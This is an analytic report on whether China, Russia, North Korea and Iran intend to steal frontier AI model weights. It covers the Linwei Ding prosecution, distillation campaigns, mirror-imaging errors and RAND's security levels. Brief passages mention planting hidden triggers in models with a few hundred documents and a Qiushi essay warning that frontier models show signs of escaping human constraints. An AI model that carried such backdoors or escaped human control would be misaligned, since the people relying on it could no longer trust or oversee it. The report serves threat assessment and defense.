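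These explanations imply different intentions. If tighter control caused the fall, some of the earlier theft may have been private business that the leadership never ordered. If the indictments and the threat of sanctions caused it, the leaders probably still wanted foreign trade secrets and might resume stealing them once the risk fell. FireEye couldn't separate the causes, but it found that the groups had not changed together. One kept breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools until mid-2016. Another switched from American targets to Taiwan, India and Japan. This makes a single order to all the groups unlikely. But FireEye doubted that the government directed all 72 groups equally, so an order might have reached only those closest to the government.

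The hackers may also have become better at hiding. At least one group replaced its tools after a public report exposed them, and FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, depending on who its customers were.

The decline in Chinese hacking hurt FireEye's business. According to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* (2016), the company cut its revenue forecast for the year by about $70 million, partly because the break-ins it investigated had become smaller. Companies that sell protection usually gain from alarming reports, so FireEye's finding that the threat had shrunk deserves more trust than the opposite finding would have.

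The wording of the pledge made violations harder to identify. It covered only theft for economic advantage, not ordinary spying, so whether a theft broke it depended on what the thief's employer meant to do with the files. One group broke into an American software company in December 2012, came back in 2014 for data on navigation projects, and returned in early 2016 to view files on the same project. Such software might be useful to an airline or a missile designer. FireEye's analysts wrote that they could not classify thefts like this without seeing how the thieves used the data. In The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors*, an interviewee made the same point about Japanese and South Korean conglomerates that also supply armies, and added that China often works through contractors, which hides the government's role.

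In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking technology companies from about 2006 to 2018 in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. American officials said this broke the pledge, Beijing denied it, and the case has not come to trial. If the charges are true, the optimists of 2016 were wrong to take the fall as a sign that China was keeping its pledge. Some of the work may have moved from the army's hackers, whom investigators had learned to recognise, to more careful people working for the ministry. That would explain both the fall and the charges, but it is a guess.

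### Break-ins at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing two people who knew about it. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, and so took no weights. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

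The executives may well have been right, but a company embarrassed by a break-in has reason to prefer that answer, and the FBI had no chance to check it when the evidence was fresh. As it stands, the intrusion is not evidence of any state's intentions. It does show that outsiders may learn of a break-in at a frontier developer more than a year late, and only because someone discloses it.

An attempt in 2024 has a stronger, though still loose, connection to a state. In May the security company Proofpoint described malicious emails sent to fewer than ten people, all apparently linked to a single leading American AI organisation. It thought the senders probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI. In October OpenAI said that a suspected China-based group had sent its employees deceptive emails carrying the same malware, and that its defences had stopped them.

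The senders chose a handful of people because of where they worked, so this was not random crime. But "suspected of being based in China" describes only location, and FireEye had found contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals among the Chinese groups as well as soldiers. Because the emails were blocked, it is also unknown what the senders would have looked for next, which could have been research plans, customer records or weights.

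### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Much more is known about Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen whom Google hired in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023 he copied 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal account, according to prosecutors quoted in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the trade secrets among them, which covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, but does not mention weights.

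During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, spent five months in China meeting investors, and began setting up his own company there, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

American prosecutors can charge such a theft under two sections of the federal criminal code. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison for each count and requires an intent to benefit someone economically. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years and requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Ding argued that he could not be guilty of espionage because no government had sponsored him and he had not passed on any secrets.

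Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments before the trial. He held that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, so prosecutors did not have to show that Beijing had asked for Google's secrets or even knew about them. He also held that the benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical. But prosecutors had to show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, as distinct from the Chinese economy or himself, and Chhabria already thought this "dubious".

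At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors showed that Ding had cited China's AI policies to investors, and had applied in late 2023 to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai authorities, promising to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure. They also said he had planned to work with two state-controlled bodies on a supercomputer and on chips. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had "intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him on seven counts of each crime. A senior FBI official then said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

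On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. Ding had finished copying the files by spring 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. At a hearing in June the judge had said it was "very hard for me to conclude that he had that intent in April" from what Ding did in the autumn. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have conceived the plan as early as May 2022. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which Chhabria found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government. At most, he wrote, Ding had by late 2023 "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge also called the theft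 "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing.

An acquittal doesn't oblige an intelligence analyst to think a state link unlikely, because analysts don't need proof beyond reasonable doubt. But even the prosecutors' case concerned what Ding hoped to gain from the Chinese government, and they did not claim that any official had asked him for Google's files. A government that publicly rewards people for bringing AI skills home will attract a few who also bring stolen documents, whether or not it wants them. The case is therefore evidence that China wants better AI infrastructure, which its leaders say openly, and almost no evidence of a collection requirement.

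The American government continued to act against Ding's associates after the acquittal, and in October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, a venture investor called MiraclePlus, two of its funds and a partnership that one of the funds owns. None is a government body. The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so the department did not have to show a link to the state. Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026) identifies Chinese companies as the apparent beneficiaries.

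### The distillation campaigns

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

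Anthropic said it had traced some of the accounts to particular employees of these companies. This is good evidence about the companies, but it doesn't connect them to the state. Anthropic also found DeepSeek asking Claude for inoffensive ways to answer politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid subjects that Beijing censors. But every Chinese AI company must follow the censorship rules, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek was distilling Claude for the government.

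In an April memo, the White House also accused China of industrial-scale distillation. The White House promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed official account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), which named six companies.

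| Company | Period | What the agencies say it did |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o data to train Kimi-K2 and Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi-K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Improved its Qwen models' software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation |
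| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Distilled reasoning and software skills from Claude and Gemini for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Improved the coding and agentic functions of its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data |

The agencies wrote that the companies had done this "likely with Chinese government awareness". On ODNI's scale, "likely" would mean a probability of 55 to 80 percent. In the advisory's summary, the agencies do not say that Beijing ordered the campaigns, paid for them or received the results. Some awareness is almost certain by now, because OpenAI made its accusation publicly in January 2025. The agencies may have meant that the government knew earlier or in more detail, but they did not say so.

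Any officials who knew about the distillation and did nothing were tolerating it, which is some evidence about their attitude to foreign companies' property but weak evidence about theft by the state's own hackers. Distillation breaks a supplier's terms of use, and the companies doing it bear most of the risk. Stealing weights would mean breaking into a foreign company's most closely guarded computers, and a government that ordered it would bear much of the blame. The headline of Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, attributes the extraction to China, but the agencies attributed it to companies.

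Some details in the advisory are also wrong or questionable. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek had released the original R1 and V3. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may have had the updates in mind, but their dates for the distillation would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away for anyone to build on. They also treat the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' work. Scale is a poor measure of distillation's importance. Billions of distilled tokens are few compared with the almost 15 trillion tokens of text on which DeepSeek reported training V3,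 but a small number of good examples late in training can make a large difference. These problems don't make the main accusation doubtful, since Anthropic had reported the same conduct by three of the companies from its own records. They do suggest that the agencies did not weigh every detail as carefully as an NIE's drafters would have.

DeepSeek had denied part of the charge a year earlier. It told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It accepted that the text it had collected from the web would have contained some AI-written material. The denial contradicts the agencies on R1, at least as first released, but doesn't address Claude or the later models.

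*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Beijing responded to American pressure by threatening "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models. A government would make this threat whether it had directed the distillation campaigns, ignored them or believed the accusations were false, so the threat shouldn't change an analyst's view.

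The distillation campaigns could make stealing weights less attractive. If the agencies are right that distillation saves the Chinese companies a good deal of time and money, those companies have less need for theft. If American developers manage to stop distillation, the companies may look for other methods, and some may ask their government for help. An analyst therefore can't assume the campaigns are a step towards stealing weights.

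### The public record on theft of weights

As of early December 2026, no government or frontier developer appears to have publicly accused a particular state of taking a frontier model's weights, or of trying to. Several reported cases come close. A suspected Chinese group sent malicious emails to OpenAI's staff. A hacker copied design details from OpenAI, and an engineer copied chip and data-centre secrets from Google. Chinese companies distilled American models, probably with their government's knowledge.

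In the clearest attribution to a state, Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers did this through ordinary access, without a copy of the weights. Anthropic then closed their accounts, which would not have stopped them from using a stolen copy. Such a group therefore has a reason to want the weights, but the episode isn't evidence that it has tried to get them.

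The lack of accusations is also weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because a victim might not notice one. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December, in which two people familiar with the matter said that both companies' security was at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Level 3 is enough to stop criminals but not a capable state. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August the company had described state attackers using previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said that no frontier developer's defences were adequate against them. The people quoted in the article described what a state could do, and none reported a theft.

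Ding's case gives some idea of how long a theft can go unnoticed. He copied files for about a year, stopping in spring 2023, and Google did not start investigating him until that December. He worked alone, and the judge thought his methods feeble. A trained intelligence officer in the same job would have taken more care and might have left no evidence for a court. Model weights are harder to move unnoticed because the file is far larger than the 14,000 pages Ding took, but this mainly helps developers that measure how much data leaves their networks.

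A company that notices a breach might keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did in 2023. Governments may also stay silent because an accusation can reveal how they learned of a theft. Prosecuting the atomic spy Theodore Hall, for example, would have revealed the Venona codebreaking program. American agencies may therefore know of undisclosed attempts to steal weights, so the number of public accusations is a poor guide to the number of attempts.

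The accusers that do speak often have something to gain. Anthropic competes with the three companies it named, and it argued that their conduct strengthened the case for restricting sales of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. The Justice Department wanted a conviction, and its officials made claims about Ding's theft that the judge later found the evidence could not support. The accusations can still be true. Anthropic gave specific figures, and the jury's theft verdicts stand. But these interests are a reason to trust accusers more on what happened, which they can often document, than on who ordered it and why.

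The material that intruders ignore would be better evidence of an intention to steal weights. Hackers who take customer records, source code and emails from an AI company may be after anything, so an analyst would learn little about their aims if they took weights too. The group that returned twice to the software company for material on navigation projects behaved as if somebody had asked for it. Intruders who ignored easier material and kept returning to the servers that hold an AI company's weights, or to the few engineers who can reach them, would be much stronger evidence of a collection requirement. A developer's security staff could see this pattern in their own logs, but would recognise it only if they kept records of failed attempts for years and compared them with those of other companies.

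## How rival states value frontier models, and where mirror-imaging enters

An intruder's choice of files can suggest what his government asked for, but not why it wants them or how much risk it would accept. Those depend on what its leaders think a stolen model is worth, and they may not value it as American companies do. Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), raised this problem in April 2026 when he testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

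### Lohn's two races

Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, argued that American and Chinese companies are competing for different things. American companies want the most capable system, whatever it costs. They are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, and hope it will then improve itself and give its owner a runaway lead. Chinese companies want their models widely used. They give away models that are good enough for many jobs, which takes customers from American companies and weakens the leverage Washington would have as the world's supplier. Large American firms use these models too, because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI or Anthropic. Lohn thought it would be a mistake to "mirror our fixation on being at the bleeding edge" onto China.

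His main evidence is that Beijing turns down American technology it could have. American AI companies block Chinese users, but China's internet filters also block their services. Washington loosened its controls on AI chips in late 2025, and in April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. Beijing apparently prefers to build up its own chipmakers, even if that means shortages now.

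Lohn also thought Chinese leaders might fear relying on technology that a foreign supplier could cut off in a crisis. They may also distrust the models, which can carry their makers' opinions or hidden triggers. Researchers have used only 250 documents to plant such a trigger in a model. Code leaked from Anthropic that spring contained a routine for corrupting models built to copy the company's product. Lohn concluded that Chinese incentives to steal American AI are "mixed".

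Lohn's reasons apply unevenly to stolen weights. Fear of being cut off is a reason to avoid American services but hardly a reason not to steal weights, since nobody can take back a copied file. Refusing American chips protects Chinese chipmakers, but a spy agency that keeps a stolen model to itself takes no customers from Chinese AI companies. Fear of hidden triggers does apply to stolen weights, but it matters much less to a hacking unit with an isolated test machine than to a ministry putting a model into hospitals. Lohn's evidence makes it unlikely that China would run its economy on a stolen American model, but it is little help in judging whether a small unit would want one.

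Lohn also thought the motive was growing. The best models now help users find software flaws. In 2025, a system from the security company XBOW topped a public ranking of flaw-finders, ahead of every human, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos went further. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, so Lohn argued that China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. He added that these companies hold lists of thousands of newly discovered flaws, which are tempting targets in themselves.

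The flaw lists give hackers a reason to break into an AI company even if they don't want its weights. A list is a small file that is useful the same day, so a break-in is now weaker evidence that the intruders want weights than it was a few years ago. Lohn's point about curiosity has also weakened somewhat since April. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Anthropic later developed a less capable version of Mythos for the public. Chinese companies can study that version through ordinary accounts, though they can't learn from it what Anthropic removed.

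### What Beijing does

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan to put AI into science, industry, consumption and public administration, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The plan fits Lohn's description of a race for reach, but it is weak evidence about theft, because a government that wants AI used widely might still want a better model than its own companies can make.

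The chip policy is more informative because China gives up computing hardware by limiting American chips. A government that put the fastest possible frontier progress above everything else would buy every chip it could. But according to Lohn, Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted American chips, despite both countries' limits. The companies want more American hardware than the government's policy allows, so an analyst can't infer the government's wishes from the companies' conduct, or the reverse.

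Open release of weights is harder to interpret. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, points out that Beijing could stop companies from publishing their weights and has not done so, even for strong models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Unlike some observers, Webster does not take this as an unconditional endorsement, because Xi's next point was about security and control. He thinks the government has not settled how to balance that with openness.

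A state could let its companies give model weights away and still want to steal better ones. An American analyst might miss this and reason that such a state can't think weights are worth stealing. But Webster's explanations for open release mostly concern the position of a follower. Open release wins attention, investors and foreign users for companies that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves, and it undercuts the prices of American rivals. These benefits don't reduce the value of a model that is six months ahead.

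DeepSeek's researchers reportedly had to hand in their passports in 2025, while the company went on publishing its weights. If the report is right, someone in authority in China thought the researchers' knowledge needed more protection than the finished model. A government with those priorities might also direct its spies abroad to seek training methods and engineers before weights.

### Does Beijing want general AI?

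Scholars who think Lohn's contrast is too sharp argue that China wants frontier AI as well as wide use. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson (2025) traces this aim from a 2017 national plan, through an AGI institute that Beijing's city government backed in 2020, to the AI Plus initiative. He thinks the Party sees wide use and frontier research as supporting each other, and cites Xi's call to the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

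The local projects are good evidence, because cities spent money on something they called AGI. Johnson's reading of the national documents is weaker. The passages he quotes from AI Plus concern software agents, scientific models and an "intelligent economy", and "applied AGI" is his own label for them. He also thinks a 2018 speech by Xi "presupposed AGI ambitions" although Xi did not use the term, and a reading that counts such documents as support is hard to disprove.

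Translation adds to the difficulty because the Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks "general-purpose AI" was a safe reading in 2017 but no longer is. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring "pathways toward the development of" AGI and mentions general-purpose models separately, but its executive summary leaves AGI out. Zilan Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

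The doubters include prominent Chinese figures. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, thinks getting AI to everyone matters more to China than chasing AGI, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds a similar view. A writer in the High Capacity newsletter thinks Beijing does not seem to care about a race to AGI, while officials in Washington have compared it to the race for the atomic bomb. But after the release of Kimi K3 and another strong Chinese model, a writer for The Wire China called it a misconception that Beijing's interest in economic uses means China isn't "AGI-pilled".

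Company leaders often make bolder claims about AI than officials do. ChinaTalk (2025) quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calling AGI a certainty and predicting that AI will go on to surpass humans. Johnson treats a similar remark by Wu as a sign of what the party-state thinks, but Wu was speaking at his own company's conference and sells computing power to AI developers.

Chinese researchers may also have a different system in mind. Qian finds that many of them expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, often as robots. Zheng Nanning, a professor who holds similar views, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes developers who hope that data from a whole city's activity will lead to AGI. If leaders accept this theory, they will see an American language model as only one component of AGI, and wide use of AI as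 a way to reach the frontier instead of an alternative to it.

The dispute over whether rival leaders believe in AGI matters less for theft than it might seem. Leaders with no interest in AGI could still want a model that finds software flaws for their hackers, and leaders committed to AGI might prefer training methods to a single model's weights. Belief in AGI would make the most difference if leaders also thought that a few months' lead could become permanent, because a stolen model could then be worth almost any risk. Many people in American AI companies believe a lead could become permanent, but Chinese officials have given little public sign that they do.

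### What the spy chief and the Party's journal published

Chen Yixin's opinion of American models matters because he runs the Ministry of State Security, one of the agencies most likely to be asked to obtain model weights. In September 2025 he accused unnamed countries of exploiting their "first-mover advantage" in cyberspace (Jiang 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). The following April he described military AI as a main front in great-power rivalry (MLex 2026, *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry*). In September 2026 he described Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

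Chen's article shows that he follows these models by name and considers them dangerous. That would be a good reason to want a copy, if only to learn how to defend against such models. But a minister with no plan to steal anything would probably have written the same article, since it also helps him ask for money and staff, and Western governments were warning about the same models. The article is better evidence of a general wish to have these models than of a collection requirement.

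Chen's first warning was about the threat to "political security", by which he meant hostile people using AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. An American security official would probably have begun with cyberattacks or weapons. A service with Chen's priorities would be wary of giving the public access to an American model.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, published an essay on the problems of governing AI globally, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, under the name Qing Yuan, 青原 (2026). The writer warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that threaten human survival. A shorter version on the journal's website, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), includes the same warning. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) cites the China specialist Matt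 Sheehan's judgment that this was the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, but adds that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Leaders who shared this fear might hesitate to run a powerful model whose makers they distrust, or they might equally want to examine one before it surprised them. The essay can't settle which, and most of it concerns other matters, such as poor countries' lack of computing power and the unilateral export controls of "individual countries". It suggests beginning cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief, because trust between the great powers is low, and does not propose slowing down.

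### Errors of projection and their direction

American analysts can mirror-image in several ways when they think about Chinese theft of weights. Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so an analyst who corrects only one may end up further from the truth.

| What the analyst assumes about Beijing | Why it may be wrong | Effect on the estimated chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the same prize, the most capable model | It may care more about wide use, robots or domestic chips | Too high |
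| It fears being caught as much as Washington would | It has paid little for earlier thefts | Too low |
| It keeps companies and the state apart, as the United States does | Its services may steal on behalf of industry | Too low |
| It would trust a foreign model as readily as American firms do | It worries about hidden triggers and foreign political ideas | Too high |
| It would use American words for its aims | Chinese laboratories may do similar work without mentioning AGI | Too low |

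Analysts who assume that a rival values model weights for the same reasons they do can also underestimate its intent to steal them. An analyst who thinks of weights as a commercial product, for example, may overlook how much a hacking unit could do in three months with a model that will soon be out of date. American weights would be worth less to China, however, if it is closer to the frontier than Americans suppose. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos says it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Chinese laboratories have no better models than the ones they have released.

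A state's fear of being caught depends on how large a loss its leaders expect and how likely they think it is, as it did for Khrushchev in 1962. Experience has probably kept both estimates low in Beijing. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, noted in June that the United States had sanctioned no Chinese AI developer since 2024. China also already lives with American chip controls, so the threat of more frightens it less than it would a country that had none. But Washington might overlook the harm to China's image. Chen and others present China as the open and generous alternative to American monopoly, and proof that it had stolen an American model would undermine that claim in the countries it is trying to impress.

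The relationship between companies and the state is the easiest to misjudge, and analysts can err in either direction. American agencies say that they don't steal trade secrets to help American companies. An analyst used to this rule may underrate the chance that a Chinese service would collect for Alibaba or DeepSeek, as the Soviet system did for its ministries. The opposite error is to treat every act of a Chinese company, including the distillation campaigns, as an act of state. CNAS's view that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries" between state, military and private sector would imply this if taken literally. That reading doesn't fit the chip smuggling or Alibaba's decision to keep one of its strongest models closed, which Webster attributes to business reasons.

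As for trust, the Ministry of State Security publicly warned in August 2025 about people manipulating the data that AI learns from, according to *AI* (Lan, 2025), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review. The warning supports Lohn's claim that Beijing takes this danger seriously. The last assumption in the table comes from Qian's work. She points out that the Chinese company MiniMax, which its peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. American laboratories would call this a step towards AI that improves itself, but MiniMax did not, so an analyst who searched Chinese speeches for talk of AGI would miss this evidence.

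### Assuming an unlimited appetite

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, comes close to the opposite error in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026). He treats distillation, spying, recruitment and even subsidised electricity for data centres as parts of one coordinated campaign, or as steps towards nationalising the industry. He writes that espionage campaigns against American AI companies are "no doubt underway".

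His best evidence comes from another industry. From about 2013 to 2018, a Chinese intelligence officer, Yanjun Xu, recruited employees and coordinated hacking to steal aircraft engine designs and other secrets from American and French companies. An American jury convicted him in 2021. The state itself was plainly collecting commercial technology, and it continued after the 2015 pledge. This case deserves considerable weight in any estimate of the chance of a similar effort against AI companies.

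The evidence about AI is weaker. Mahmood writes that Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, but prosecutors never showed this. He cites an estimate that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American companies took their first degree in China, whose law requires citizens to help its intelligence services. The estimate describes how many people Beijing could try to pressure, but it doesn't show that Beijing has tried, and it counts degrees, not nationality. Mahmood also relays a report that industry insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier weights.

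If China were regularly stealing weights and passing them to its companies, the companies' models should sometimes match the American ones within weeks. Mahmood himself describes a steady lag of several months, which he thinks distillation explains. The lag is some evidence against regular theft on behalf of companies, but not against a single theft by an intelligence service that kept the model for its own use.

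Assuming that a rival wants everything also makes the estimate useless for ranking dangers. Spies have limited time and people, and if everything is a target, the analyst can't advise a company whether to guard its weights, its training methods or its staff first. Mahmood suggests that one helpful sign would be Beijing nationalising its AI developers. He thinks their researchers could then tell the spy services directly what they needed. That would resemble the Soviet requirements system, and researchers who wanted weights could ask the agency able to get them.

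### How Washington may look from Beijing

Chinese analysts can also misread American evidence, and their mistakes could affect how much Chinese leaders want American weights. On 26 September 2026, just after a summit with Xi, President Trump ruled out cooperating with China on AI, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order's practical purpose was to bring US state rules under federal control, and it gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, but a reader in Beijing could take it as a declaration of what Washington is building.

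Beijing may also assume that American companies act on their government's orders, since Chinese companies often have to. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to selected organisations could then look like Washington giving a weapon to its friends. Webster describes the government's own attempt to control access as "somewhat confused", and Axios reported in June that officials were still arguing about how to release Anthropic's newer models. Chinese analysts who expect a plan may find it hard to believe that there was so little planning. In comments published by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Cai Cuihong, an America specialist at the university, sees one premise behind the AI policies of three successive administrations, that China is the main strategic competitor. That is a fair reading of the policy, but a shared premise doesn't mean that the companies and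 the government coordinate.

Other Chinese analysts may underrate American ambitions. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an article by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who argues that heavy American spending on AI has done little to raise productivity outside the technology industry. Productivity is a natural measure for someone whose government wants AI in every factory, but it is a poor guide to what a hacking unit could do with Mythos.

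An official who agreed with Jiang would see little reason to risk stealing model weights, but one who thought Washington was secretly preparing an AI weapon might order the theft out of fear, even if he had no interest in AGI. Such fear can reinforce itself, as it did in the KGB's RYAN programme. American statements are part of the evidence, and an analyst should ask how Beijing interpreted them before deciding what it wants.

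### Russia, North Korea and Iran

There is much less public evidence about what these three states want from AI companies than there is for China, so any judgment has to rely on their past conduct. All three can download Chinese models for free. Webster puts the best of these about six months behind the leading American models, so a thief would gain the difference between the two. That difference may still be large for hacking. Webster cites an American and British government analysis that rated the top Chinese models significantly behind the top American ones in offensive cyber ability.

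Russia has the strongest reason of the three to want weights for espionage, and the most skilled hackers. In early 2024 Microsoft said that a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service had read the email of senior Microsoft staff and used what it found to reach some of the company's source code. Russia's own AI companies are well behind, and Western sanctions make it hard for them to buy chips. Russia could probably run a stolen model for its spies and armed forces but not for its whole economy. It might also see value in publishing the weights, which would hurt American companies without requiring any chips. The public signs so far are of ordinary misuse, with Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 including Russia-linked actors among those abusing Claude.

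North Korea steals mainly for money. The FBI blamed it for taking about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. It has also placed many of its IT workers in remote jobs at American companies under false names, which gives it access without hacking. North Korea could use a stolen model to find new victims, try to sell it, or demand a ransom. Webster writes that running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. North Korea could afford that, though it would have to smuggle the chips or rent computers abroad. It is already under such heavy sanctions that the threat of more would probably not deter it.

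Iran has been at war with the United States this year, so it has less to lose from being caught than before. Its motives are probably military help and revenge, and for revenge it might prefer to destroy or leak a model. It has few advanced chips, so running one would be difficult. Mahmood cites a report that Iran attacked American forces in April 2026 with weapons that used Chinese AI. If the report is right, Iran already has a supplier for some of what it needs, and stealing weights from a well-defended company would be a hard way to get the rest.

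Webster thinks a serious incident might lead China to stop its companies from publishing their most advanced models. Russia, North Korea and Iran would then lose a free substitute for American ones, and American weights would become more valuable to them, even if their attitude to the United States had not changed.

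## Security levels, forecasts and war games: how current assessments treat intention

Several published assessments address the theft of model weights. The best known, RAND's 2024 study, grades how well a company is defended and leaves open whether any state intends to attack it. Others make claims about China's intentions, usually with more confidence than their evidence supports.

### How RAND built its scale

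RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts (31 according to their conclusion), including fourteen people in senior posts at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. They included a method if they found a real attack that had used it, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched that it had been used in secret.

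They then sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined each security level as the protection needed against one class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
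| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on an isolated network, except those in use for customers |

Level 3 requires two independent layers of security, level 4 requires four and level 5 requires eight. In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

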